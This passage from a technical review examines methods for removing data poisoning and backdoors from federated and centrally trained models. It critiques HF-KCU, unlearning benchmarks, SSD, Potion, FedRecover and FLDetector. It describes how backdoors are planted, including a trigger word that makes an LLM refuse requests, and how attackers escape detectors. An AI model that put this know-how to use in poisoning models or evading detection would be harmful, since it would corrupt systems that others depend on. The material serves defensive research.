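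- **Proximity.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current model.
- **Non-convergence.** Most networks stop training early, so the gradients don't cancel as the formula assumes.

The other two errors, from the linear approximation and the equation solver, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, roughly how the model would change if it lost one example while its other predictions stayed close to the current ones. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled examples but poorly suited to repairing a poisoned model, because the repair has to change the current predictions.

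### HF-KCU

Mahdavi and colleagues apply these tools to federated learning in a method called HF-KCU, for "Hessian-free Krylov causal unlearning". "Krylov" refers to the set of vectors that the conjugate gradient method searches. Let D_u be the data to be removed.

1. The server sends the model to all clients.
2. Each client i that holds part of D_u computes its gradient g_i on those data. It then runs ten passes of conjugate gradients with the Hessian of its own loss and λ = 0.01, to get v_i ≈ (H_i + λI)⁻¹g_i.
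3. It shortens v_i, if necessary, to 1% of the length of the model's parameter vector, multiplies it by −α_i and sends the result.
4. Every other client sends zero.
5. The server averages these corrections, weighted by each client's share p_i of the data, and adds the average to the model.

The causal weight α_i is

α_i = ‖g_i‖ / Σ_j ‖g_j‖

for clients that hold removed data, where the sum runs over those clients, and zero for everyone else. Besides limiting the correction to clients that held the data, Mahdavi and colleagues want to protect what the others taught the model, especially when clients' data differ and a careless edit could erase rare knowledge.

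A more basic problem is that the printed formula has the wrong sign. Guo and colleagues add the removed data's gradient, multiplied by the inverse Hessian, whereas HF-KCU subtracts it. Subtracting it moves the model towards the removed client's optimum. Without damping or the length limit, the one-parameter model would go from 3.5 to 5.67, closer to the attacker's 10. Adding it would give 1.33. The attack did weaken in the backdoor experiment, so the code may differ from the paper.

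### Do the weights identify a causal effect?

The size of a client's gradient shows how strongly its data would change the finished model, not how much they changed it during training. A client that changed the model a lot can have a small gradient, because once a model has learned a backdoor well, its loss and gradient on the triggered examples are both small. If one attacker succeeded and has a gradient of length 0.1, and another failed and has one of length 0.9, the successful attacker gets only a tenth of the weight.

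The weights also add up to one however many attackers there are. If 20 attackers have equal data and send the same v, each gets α = 0.05, and their combined correction is no larger than for a single attacker. The influence formula in the paper's appendix weights each client only by its share of the data, which would make the correction 20 times larger.

When a single client leaves, as in the main experiments, its weight is 1, so those experiments do not test whether gradient size is a good way to divide the correction.

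The zero weights leave out the indirect effect, because how far an attacker moved the model depends on how steeply the honest clients' losses curve. If those losses curved twice as steeply in the example, training would settle at 2.8 instead of 4, and the attacker's influence would fall from 3 to 1.8. But HF-KCU's correction, even with its sign reversed, would grow from 2 to 2.4, because it contains no information about the honest clients' curvature.

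Zero weights also do not protect the honest clients from change, because all clients share one model and the server adds the correction to it. The paper's proof of "causal isolation" shows only that unaffected clients send a zero, which is true by definition.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, take nearly the opposite view for training without a server. To remove a whole client, they use the average Hessian of the remaining clients, add noise, and apply the correction to every client's model, reasoning that the removed client's influence has spread to all of them. They prove an (ε, δ) guarantee for strongly convex losses. Their experiments cover ordinary data, not backdoors.

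### Would an attacker cooperate?

HF-KCU and the decentralised method both have the departing client compute the correction, so they are unreliable after an attack for the same reason as the method of Halimi and colleagues.

Mahdavi and colleagues do analyse dishonesty, but only within limits. If an attacker changes the Hessian by at most e and the gradient by at most ρ, and the smallest curvature μ is greater than e, the correction is wrong by at most

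e‖g‖/(μ(μ − e)) + ρ/(μ − e)

With μ = 0.1, e = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, this is 12, while the correct step is at most 10 long. They say they don't claim robustness against unconstrained adaptive attacks or colluding clients.

A server could avoid the problem by using the first formula, w − H_R⁻¹g_R, which needs nothing from the attacker. It works whether the attacker trained on real data or invented its updates, because it starts from the model's current weights. However, the retained clients, which send zero under HF-KCU, must all compute a gradient and then one Hessian product per pass, so ten passes take 11 exchanges with the server.

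### What the experiments found

In the main test, ten clients trained a classifier of small photographs for 20 rounds, and one client with about a tenth of the data was then removed. The baselines were gradient ascent, FedEraser and SISA.

| Model | Accuracy | Membership inference success | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 71.76% | 85.0% | – |
| Retrained | 70.79% | 50.0% | 1 |
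| Gradient ascent | 10.00% | 75.0% | 8.5 |
| FedEraser | 69.52% | 52.0% | 5 |
| SISA | 67.80% | 54.0% | 3.3 |
| HF-KCU | 71.16% | 49.9% | 47.75 |

The abstract gives the gap to retraining as 0.60 points, but that figure is the gap between HF-KCU and the model before removal. The gap between HF-KCU and the retrained model is 0.37 points. This is better than claimed but still weak evidence, since doing nothing would leave a gap of only 0.97 points.

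Accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of retraining on the digit and clothing datasets and with two larger networks. With 200 clients, it was 34.1%, compared with 37.9% for retraining.

A backdoor is a harder test. One of the ten clients poisoned half of its data:

| Model | Accuracy | Attack success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 72.65% | 84.35% | – |
| HF-KCU | 72.61% | 71.37% | 4.34 |
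| Retrained | 72.58% | 9.64% | 1,867.89 |

HF-KCU was 430 times faster than retraining, but achieved only 17% of the reduction in attack success that retraining did. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend it as a first line of defence, followed by retraining. However, the backdoor still works on seven of every ten triggered inputs after HF-KCU, so the method does little to contain the attack before retraining.

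The limit on the correction's length may explain the small effect. Each client's correction can be at most 1% as long as the parameter vector, and the server multiplies it by the client's share of the data. The correction from a client with one-tenth of the data can therefore move the model by only about 0.1% of the parameter vector's length. It is surprising that such a small change would bring membership inference down to the level seen after retraining.

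The evidence for the causal weights is contradictory. According to the paper's text, dropping them nearly triples the distance to the retrained model, from 0.032 to 0.089 of that model's length. In the results table, the distance is 1.409 with the weights and 1.406 without them, and accuracy is slightly higher without them. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would have a relative distance of 1.41.

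### Whether the error bound certifies removal

HF-KCU's bound on the distance to the retrained model adds up the errors from stopping conjugate gradients early, using inexact Hessian products, and combining the clients' corrections. The paper puts the last error at the order of 1/√N for N clients. The bound has no term for the length limit, the causal weights, the use of one client's Hessian, or the quadratic approximation. The paper also says about ten conjugate gradient passes are enough for 1% accuracy at κ = 100, but its formula gives 27.

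Mahdavi and colleagues then derive a bound on the total variation distance between the results of HF-KCU and of retraining. The bound doesn't follow, because without added noise an observer may be able to tell even very close models apart. The proof moves from close parameters to close predictions, so at best it supports a claim about matching behaviour.

Guo and colleagues address this gap by adding a random linear term to the loss before training, which hides the error that a later Newton step leaves. After each removal, the operator adds a bound on the new error to a running total, and retrains once the total exceeds what the random term can hide. In a test on photographs of scenes, with a linear classifier on top of a public network, the method lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% and allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining.

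### Training a model that suits the correction

An operator can also choose a model for which the quadratic approximation is exact. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, do this by replacing a neural network f with its linear approximation around a pretrained model w_p:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w_p) + ∇f(x; w_p)·(w − w_p)

The output is now linear in the parameters w, although it still depends on the input x in a complicated way. Squared error plus a small penalty on large parameters gives a quadratic loss with a single optimum. The clients train this model with FedAvg and send the server their last gradients.

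To remove a client, the server averages the gradients of the others and takes a Newton step. It estimates the Hessian from a data set it holds, which it or a trusted client supplied for pretraining. The attacker and the retained clients don't have to do anything more. The linear form lowers accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.8 points on digits, clothing and small photographs.

In the removal tests, one client put a trigger on all its images. The experiments in the last three rows of the table trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained image network.

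| Images | Accuracy, corrected | Attack success, corrected | Accuracy, retrained | Attack success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.1% | 7.2% | 96.3% | 3.1% |
| Clothing | 86.4% | 7.3% | 86.6% | 4.6% |
| Small photographs | 65.2% | 17.8% | 65.1% | 12.3% |
| Several artistic styles | 89.7% | 7.6% | 89.7% | 8.9% |
| Twenty kinds of object | 93.1% | 6.1% | 93.1% | 5.5% |
| Flowers | 95.3% | 6.0% | 97.1% | 12.5% |

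These results are much better than HF-KCU's, although the models and attacks differ. The correction removed most of each backdoor but lowered accuracy on digits by six points.

"Certified" again means a bound on parameter distance, since the server adds no noise. The bound grows with the error left by FedAvg, the error in solving for the step, and the mismatch between the server's data and the retained clients' data. Jin and colleagues assume all the data come from the same source, which makes the mismatch small. With 1% of the training data, they estimated the curvature to within 0.4%, but they checked only one direction. The inverse Hessian magnifies errors most in the flattest directions, which that check may have missed. When clients held different mixtures of digits, accuracy after the correction was 87–92%, compared with 96% for retraining.

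The ridge-regression design that stores each client's sums avoids this approximation, but it can train only the last layer.

### Limits for convex losses

Even for convex losses, the Newton step is exact only if the loss is quadratic. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) proves for a closely related step that removing m of n examples leaves an error of at most order m²/n² when the loss is strongly convex. The noise needed to hide the error grows at the same rate. Removing 20% of the data instead of 1%, as when a fifth of the clients are malicious, multiplies both the error bound and the noise by 400.

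Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate typical errors for logistic regression, a standard classifier, with d parameters and n random inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton step's average error after removing k random examples is kd/n². If d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k), or ten for 100 parameters and one example. For the worst choice of examples, the Newton step's error rises to (k² + kd)/n². Coordinated attackers may be closer to this case. The analysis requires k to be far below √n, so it covers at most a few hundred removals from a million examples.

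A second Newton step makes the correction more accurate. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) considers models whose number of parameters, p, grows with the amount of data. For a fixed number of removals, the error shrinks like p^−0.5 after one step and p^−1.5 after two. Increasing p from 100 to 10,000 therefore divides the one-step error by 10 and the two-step error by 1,000.

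Suriyakumar and Wilson also found a failure that a better correction step would not fix. Operators often choose settings such as penalty strength by trying several values on the training data. The removed examples affected that choice, but the correction changes the parameters and keeps the setting. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that all approximate methods proposed up to then fail in this case. An attacker who took part while the operator was choosing the learning rate or the penalty could influence the model in the same way, and retraining with the old settings would also preserve that influence.

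## Do approximate methods remove poison when they are tested?

Most results come from researchers testing their own methods, often against one or two attacks. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight existing methods against the same set of attacks. No method removed every poison, even though each was given a complete list of the poisoned examples.

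They trained their models in one place, without federated learning. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The other was GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative.

### The poisons

The indiscriminate poison is a form of untargeted poisoning. The attacker finds parameters with which the model performs badly, then alters some training images until their gradient cancels the gradient of the clean images at those parameters. Training can then settle there because the total gradient is zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues let the attacker change these images without limit, which they admit may be unrealistic.

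A targeted poison makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker slightly alters training pictures from the category it wants the model to assign to the target, and leaves their labels correct. It chooses the alterations so that training on these pictures moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the target picture with the false label. This attack worked on only about 30% of the targets. For GPT-2, the researchers instead used a backdoor, giving false labels to training reviews that contained the word "Disney".

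Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced the third poison, which is normally distributed (Gaussian) random noise. They added it to a small share of the photographs, or to the numbers that represent the words of a review. It barely affects the model's accuracy. They designed it to measure how much of the removed data's influence remains.

### How the noise works as a measuring device

The tester keeps a copy of the noise ξ added to each example. After the removal, the tester takes the original example without noise and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a photograph, g gives how fast the loss would change if each pixel changed. The score is

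I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise never influenced the model, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean.

In one test with 750 noisy photographs, the mean score was 0.35 away from zero before removal and 0.23 away afterwards. For fresh noise, it was 0.01 away. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the remaining shift of 0.23, because the mean of 750 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 1/√750, or about 0.04. Individual scores vary much more than 0.23, so the shift is little help in judging any one photograph.

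Testers can also express the results as a detection rate. They set a threshold that only 1% of fresh noise exceeds, then measure the share of removed examples that exceed it. If removal were complete, that share would be 1%.

A model that fails this test still contains a trace of the removed data, but it doesn't necessarily misbehave. Failing is therefore stronger evidence against a claim of privacy than against a claim that the model was repaired after an attack.

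### What the eight methods achieved

Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

- Three methods continued training on the clean examples. One trained all layers, one did the same with random noise in each step, and one trained only the last three layers.
- One reset the last three layers and trained them again.
- Gradient ascent increased the loss on the poisoned examples. NegGrad+ combined this with training on clean ones.
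- SCRUB trained the model to keep its old answers on clean examples and move away from them on poisoned ones.
- SSD shrank the weights that mattered much more for the poisoned examples than for the others.

The table shows results for six of them when 1.5% of the photographs contained noise.

| Method | Accuracy | Noisy photographs detected |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 2.8% |
| Further training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
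| Further training, last three layers | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Last three layers reset | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| Further training with noise | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% (ideal) |

Further training preserved accuracy but barely changed the trace. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the trace was already faint before removal. With the threshold set so that 10% of fresh noise exceeds it, the test detected 11.9% of the noisy reviews before removal and 11.7–12.1% after four of the methods.

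The indiscriminate poison produced a different ranking. These are accuracies on ordinary photographs after removal with the full budget:

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training, last three layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Last three layers reset | 49.9% | 43.3% |
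| NegGrad+ or gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, further training recovered 17 of the 20 points lost to the attack. SCRUB recovered more than 14 points according to the paper's table, although the text describes it as failing completely against this poison. Methods that changed only the last layers made the damage worse.

No method removed the targeted poison or the "Disney" backdoor. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted poison in the image classifier but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. The paper's title is therefore right that no method handles every attack, but simple further training worked fairly well against the attack that reduced overall accuracy.

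### Why further training may miss the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that poisoned data moves the model further than ordinary data does, so a method with a small budget can't bring it back. They tested this with logistic regression on top of a fixed image network, where each data set has a single best solution. Removing 384 poisoned examples moved that solution much further than removing 384 ordinary ones.

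The other explanation is that poison moves the model in directions that clean data don't affect. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every clean example. Poisoned examples with x₂ = 1 have pushed w₂ from 0 to 5. With squared error, the gradient for w₂ is the prediction error times x₂, which is zero for clean examples. Training on clean examples therefore leaves w₂ at 5, however long it runs, and the prediction for any input with x₂ = 1 is 5 too high. A larger budget would not fix this, although it would solve the problem of distance.

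The evidence for the second explanation comes from linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the training steps on clean data with the direction the model needed to move to remove the chosen examples. The two were nearly at right angles for poison, but better aligned for ordinary examples whose removal required an equally large change.

Neither experiment tested a whole neural network. The linear regression experiment also used indiscriminate poison, and further training largely repaired the damage from that kind of poison in the image classifier. Access to the poisoned examples is not enough either, since gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD all use them and none worked reliably.

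### MUBox: success depends on the attack

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 methods, including retraining and SISA, and got better results against a standard backdoor. They used the same type of image classifier and the same photographs, and again gave each method the full list of poisoned examples. In one attack, they swapped labels between pairs of categories on 2,500 or 5,000 images. In the other, they put a 4 × 4 pixel patch on 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, and gave them all the same target label.

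Most methods neutralised the backdoor without losing much accuracy, but five did not. One, L-CODEC, left a model that put every input in the target category, with 10% accuracy and an attack success rate near 100%.

Success against one attack did not predict success against another:

| Method | 2,500 swapped labels | 5,000 swapped labels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Worked | Worked | Worked |
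| FCS | Worked | Worked | 35% attack success |
| ℓ1-sparsity | False labels remained | Best result | Worked |
| PGU | False labels remained | Accuracy fell | Worked |

Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, so better tuning might have prevented some failures.

SCRUB and SSD both removed the patch backdoor here, but neither removed the targeted poison in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who suggest that their attacks were more adversarial. The labels may also explain part of the difference. A patched image has a false label, so a removal method can directly weaken the link between the patch and that label. In the targeted attack, the poisoned images have correct labels and the target picture is not among them, so the method gets no example of the mistake it has to correct.

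### Why a membership test can miss a backdoor

Membership inference tests whether a model behaves differently on examples it trained on than on examples it has never seen. A backdoor that works well on new inputs may produce no such difference. Suppose a model gives the attacker's label, with 95% confidence, to both the triggered images from training and new triggered images. The loss is the same for both, so the test is right only 50% of the time, as it would be after perfect removal, even though the backdoor still works almost every time.

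HF-KCU passed a membership test in one experiment by Mahdavi and colleagues, but in another it left a backdoor that worked 71% of the time.

A membership test may also be too weak to detect training data reliably. The standard version classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set the threshold to allow few false alarms, the test could barely identify the training examples even before removal, so passing it afterwards was no evidence that removal had worked. A tester should first check that the test works on the original model.

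Different membership tests can also produce opposite results. Li and colleagues used a method called SalUn to remove 1,000 photographs of one category from a model. A test based on the model's confidence classified 99.3% of them as unseen, while a test based on the correctness of its answers classified none as unseen. For a model retrained without the photographs, the figures were 13.7% and 6.6%, so SalUn did not match retraining on either test.

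### Auditing a removal method

An (ε, δ) guarantee limits how well any test can distinguish the repaired model from a retrained one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) measure how well an actual test distinguishes them and calculate the smallest ε that would allow that result.

1. The auditor divides the data that may be removed into batches and picks half of them at random. It trains a model on these and the retained data, then removes the chosen batches with the method under test.
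2. From the resulting model, a prediction program guesses which batches were chosen. It knows the starting parameters and the order of the training data, and can skip batches it is unsure about.
3. The auditor repeats this several times and averages the number of correct guesses.
4. It finds the values of ε that would make so many correct guesses less than 5% likely. The upper end of that range is a lower bound on the method's true ε.

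For example, one of two batches might be chosen. The guarantee allows each of the two possible models to differ from the retrained model by up to ε, so they can differ from each other by up to 2ε. The program can be right at most e^{2ε}/(1 + e^{2ε}) of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least 1.1, ignoring sampling error. Using thousands of batches can give much larger lower bounds on ε.

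Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested removal methods on photographs in 100 categories and on lines from Shakespeare's plays. For the plays, they treated each of 300 roles as a client and made 33 of them candidates for removal. The table shows lower bounds on ε for methods that have no guarantee for these networks. In the middle column, the removed and retained photographs came from largely different categories.

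| Method | Photographs, random split | Photographs, different categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Newton-type step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

Two methods whose guarantees cover neural networks, model clipping and Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete, had much smaller bounds on the photographs. Model clipping, which limits the size of the parameters and adds noise during removal, had a bound of about zero.

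A bound of 80 combines many small leaks and does not mean that removal failed completely. By the paper's formula, it corresponds to getting about two-thirds of 3,000 guesses right. The bound also assumes δ = 0, and the version that Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive for larger δ becomes useless with thousands of batches. The large bounds therefore do not disprove an (ε, δ) claim, but they show that the models retained information about the removed data.

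A low bound doesn't prove that removal worked either. The lower bound for model clipping was about zero even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which is almost no guarantee. The audit may have been too weak to find what remained. In one test on a simple convex problem, a method certified at ε = 10 had a lower bound of only 2.5.

The audit is meant for choosing a removal method before one is needed. Testing each method in the table took 60 rounds of training and removal, far more work than retraining one model. The audit also used clean data, so it measured traces of ordinary examples rather than planted behaviour.

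### How far the evidence carries to federated learning

None of these three studies tested removal from a federated model. Their results apply most directly to repairs in which honest clients continue training, because those clients can use clean data as the central methods did. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD need the poisoned examples, which only the attacker has.

However, a federated server may have each client's updates, which the central methods did not use. An attacker's updates record the directions in which it pushed the model, including those that honest data don't affect. This may be why, in experiments by Wu and colleagues, subtracting those updates before further training removed backdoors, while further training alone left most of them working. The failures that Pawelczyk and colleagues found therefore don't show that FedRecover or FAUN would fail.

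The successful federated tests were fairly easy. Most used small image classifiers and a complete list of attackers, and the attacks either paired a visible trigger with false labels or aimed to lower general accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, report that FAUN kept backdoor success below 3% for every share of malicious clients they tried. Central methods also did well against a patch backdoor in MUBox. A targeted attack with correctly labelled images would be a harder test for FedRecover or FAUN.

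Attackers in federated learning also have more freedom. Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacker could alter only 1.5–2.5% of the training examples, and the training procedure computed the updates. A malicious client can choose its update directly and enlarge it, which could do more damage but could also leave a clearer record for the server to use.

Small differences between federated methods may be due to chance. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tested fine-tuning, gradient ascent, FedRemove and FedEraser on a search-ranking model trained by ten clients, some of them malicious. Repeating only the removal, starting from the same trained model, greatly understated how much the results varied when the training was repeated too.

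### Tests on federated language models

Clients usually fine-tune a large language model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while the original model stays fixed. In LoRA, a common method, the change to a d × k weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, d × r and r × k, which contain r(d + k) numbers in total. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. If every update shrank by this factor, the records for a 7-billion-parameter model would take up about 11 terabytes instead of the 2.8 petabytes calculated earlier. Retraining would also take less computation, because the attacker never influenced the original model and only the adapter would need retraining.

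Few tests remove an attacker from such a model. In *HermesHFL*, Sun, Liwang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 adapters to classify news articles and bank customers' questions, and removed the contributions of clients that withdrew. They report effective removal with much less computation than retraining and comparable accuracy. However, GPT-2 is a small model, and they designed their system for clients that leave by choice and may later rejoin, not for attackers.

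The timing of removal may matter a great deal when there is an attacker. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied 16 participants who exchanged adapters without a server, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model, honest participants' models behaved almost normally for the first twelve rounds. The backdoor then spread quickly, reaching a 78% success rate in the worst-affected honest model, compared with a 5% refusal rate without an attacker. Biswas and colleagues built a defence that rejects suspicious adapters during training, but they did not test removal afterwards.

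Further training may work better against some triggers than others. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server planted a backdoor in a question-answering model, and a few steps of training on clean client data gradually weakened it. The paper attributes this to the trigger being a meaning rather than a rare word. Ordinary questions may touch on the same meaning, so training on them can change the model's response to it. This fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' second explanation, since clean data would seldom contain a rare trigger word.

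Other work on removal from federated language models does not target attackers either. *Oblivionis* (2025) combines six federated training algorithms with five removal algorithms so that clients can delete their own private data. *FIRM* (2026) merges adapters from clients that suppress unwanted knowledge with adapters from clients that preserve the rest. Both rely on cooperation from the clients that hold the data to be removed, so neither tests what a server can do about an attacker.

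## What if some of the attackers have not been identified?

In nearly all the tests described so far, the removal method received a complete list of attackers or poisoned examples. A real detector will probably miss some attackers, who then take part in any retraining. The retrained model is no longer a good standard for judging removal, because it may be as badly poisoned as the model it replaces.

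Suppose the one-parameter model has two honest clients, with c = 0 and c = 2, and two attackers, both with c = 10. Training settles at 5.5. If the server finds one attacker and retrains without it, the model settles at 4, whereas training on only the honest clients would give 1. Removing half of the attackers removes only a third of their influence, because the remaining attacker's weight rises from a quarter to a third.

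### Corrective unlearning

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem corrective unlearning in their paper *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. The goal is to remove the harmful effects of manipulated data when the operator has identified only part of it. They judge a method by the model's accuracy afterwards, both on inputs that the manipulation affects, such as images with a trigger, and on all other inputs.

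They trained image classifiers in one place. In one test, they planted a backdoor by turning a few corner pixels white in some images and giving those images a false label. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. They manipulated 1% of the training data, or 10% for the cats and dogs, and identified a random 10% to 100% of the manipulated images for each method.

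Retraining had no effect on the backdoor when it left out less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% was not enough. The dataset had 500 poisoned images among 50,000, so 100 remained after 80% were removed, or 0.2% of the data. Against the swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the share of mislabelled images identified grew. This may be because correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the false labels, while no clean image counteracts the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

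Most other methods also failed against the backdoor, since they train on the remaining data or try to preserve the model's answers on that data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects retraining as the standard and notes that the task gets harder as the identified share falls. SCRUB did well on medical scans with only two labels, where moving away from the false label leaves only the correct one.

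Goel and colleagues assume that the known examples are representative of the rest. This may not hold after an attack on federated learning, because a detector tends to find the most conspicuous attackers first. The attackers it misses may have used a different trigger or a subtler method.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified. It edits the model's parameters directly, without further training, so the poisoned images that were missed cannot restore the backdoor.

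1. For each parameter i, SSD estimates an importance F_i, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter. It does this once on the known poison and once on the training data as a whole.
2. It calculates the ratio r_i = F_i(known poison) / F_i(training data).
3. If r_i is above a threshold α, it multiplies the parameter by λ/r_i, or by 1 if λ/r_i is larger than 1. The setting λ controls how strongly it shrinks the parameter.

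With α = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter with a ratio of 50 shrinks to 2% of its value, and one with a ratio of 3 stays as it is.

The training data still contain the missed poison, which raises the denominator of SSD's ratio and could make the backdoor harder to remove. The effect is small if poison is rare. Suppose a parameter's squared gradient is 100 on poisoned images and 1 on clean ones. If 1% of the images are poisoned, the average is about 2 and the ratio is about 50. If 20% are poisoned, the average is about 21 and the ratio falls to about 5, so the parameter stands out much less. SSD could therefore be less effective in most federated tests, where a large share of the clients are malicious.

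SSD did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while confusion between two categories is spread over many. The ratios fit this explanation, since a few reached about 800 in the backdoored model and none reached 200 in the model trained on swapped labels. Removing the backdoor with SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by an average of 8.9 points with ten categories and 3.3 points with 100.

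A federated server cannot run SSD directly because it has neither the poisoned examples nor the clean ones. FedUP selects weights similarly, by comparing the malicious clients' models with the honest ones. But it then has the remaining clients train the pruned model, so any missed attackers among them could plant the backdoor again.

### Potion

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) reduced the damage that SSD does, part of which they attribute to errors in the importance estimates. If the estimate for the training data is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs. Potion instead measures how strongly each parameter affects the length of the model's output vector. It uses the length itself because an earlier version, which squared the length, produced more extreme values.

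The choice of threshold causes further damage. Goel and colleagues chose settings partly by how many of the known poisoned images the model classified differently afterward. Some of those images already belonged to the attacker's target category, so their labels are correct, and changing the model's answers on them makes it less accurate. Potion lowers the threshold step by step until accuracy on the known poison, measured against the attacker's labels, falls below a fifth of its original value.

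The table averages results over two sets of photographs, with 100 to 1,000 poisoned images. The first column of results gives accuracy on triggered images, as a percentage of the accuracy that retraining without any poison would achieve.

| Method | Triggered images, 10–100% of poison known | Change in ordinary accuracy | Triggered images, one poisoned image known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.2% | – | 18.2% |
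| Retraining | 40.7% | +0.04 points | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.68 points | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 points | 68.0% |

Potion took about 11 seconds on the smaller classifier, compared with 141 for retraining. It corrected many triggered images even when it was given only one poisoned example. However, Schoepf and colleagues focus on triggers, so the problem of swapped labels remains unsolved.

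### FedRecover with an incomplete list

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with up to half of the attackers missing from the server's list, and separately with up to half of the honest clients wrongly on it. The missed attackers continued the Trim attack whenever the server asked them for an update. FedRecover's error rates nearly matched those of retraining, except under FedAvg when the detector missed at least eight (40%) of the 20 attackers among the 100 clients. The savings for clients hardly changed.

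If some attackers have not been identified, a method can closely match retraining and still leave their influence in the model, because retraining includes their contributions too. In the backdoor experiment by Goel and colleagues, retraining with 80% of the poison known kept the backdoor, so a method that matched it perfectly would have kept it as well.

Cao and colleagues attribute FedRecover's results to the fact that missed attackers can send new updates in only a few rounds. But the server also treats these attackers as honest in all the other rounds, correcting and reusing their stored updates.

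In a further test on digits, the missed attackers enlarged their backdoor updates to make up for the attackers the server had removed. If ten of 20 attackers remained, each doubled its scaling factor. The attack success rate stayed low and the error rate rose slightly. However, this test used the trimmed mean, which could discard the extreme values of all 20 attackers, so enlarged updates were unlikely to get through. The result is little evidence of how FedAvg, which has no such protection, would perform.

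An incomplete list of attackers may be good enough if the trimmed mean can handle those it misses. The trimmed mean failed against 40 attackers in the earlier digit experiment, but if a detector had found 25 of them, the remaining 15 would have been few enough for the rule to discard their extreme values. *FLDetector* is designed for this combination, with the detector removing most attackers and a robust rule handling the rest.

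### Detecting inconsistent updates

FLDetector looks for attackers during training. It predicts client i's next update from the previous one:

ĝ_i^t = g_i^{t−1} + Ĥ_t(w_t − w_{t−1})

This method resembles FedRecover's correction but uses one approximate Hessian, Ĥ_t, for all clients. The server estimates Ĥ_t from the last ten rounds and averages its prediction errors for each client over ten rounds. If the averages form more than one cluster, the server divides the clients into two groups, flags the group with the larger errors, and restarts training without it.

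The storage needed is small: about ten rounds of changes in the shared model and the combined update, plus each client's latest update. The proof that attackers have a larger expected mismatch than honest clients assumes FedAvg, a small learning rate, clients with similar data, and attackers that send their true update with the sign reversed.

The one-parameter example shows why FLDetector misses attackers that follow the training procedure. When the model moves from 0 to 2, the attacker's gradient goes from −10 to −8, exactly as the formula predicts.

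In tests on characters handwritten by 300 people, 84 of them malicious, FLDetector missed no attackers. It wrongly flagged up to 20% of the honest writers (about 43 people) under FedAvg, but at most 3% under the robust rules. Jia and colleagues got much worse results with a similar backdoor. One likely reason is that the attackers in the original tests multiplied their updates by 100, while Jia and colleagues' attackers did not enlarge theirs. The two papers also report conflicting results for the attack that computes its updates by optimisation, which is harder to explain.

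### Tracing an error back to clients

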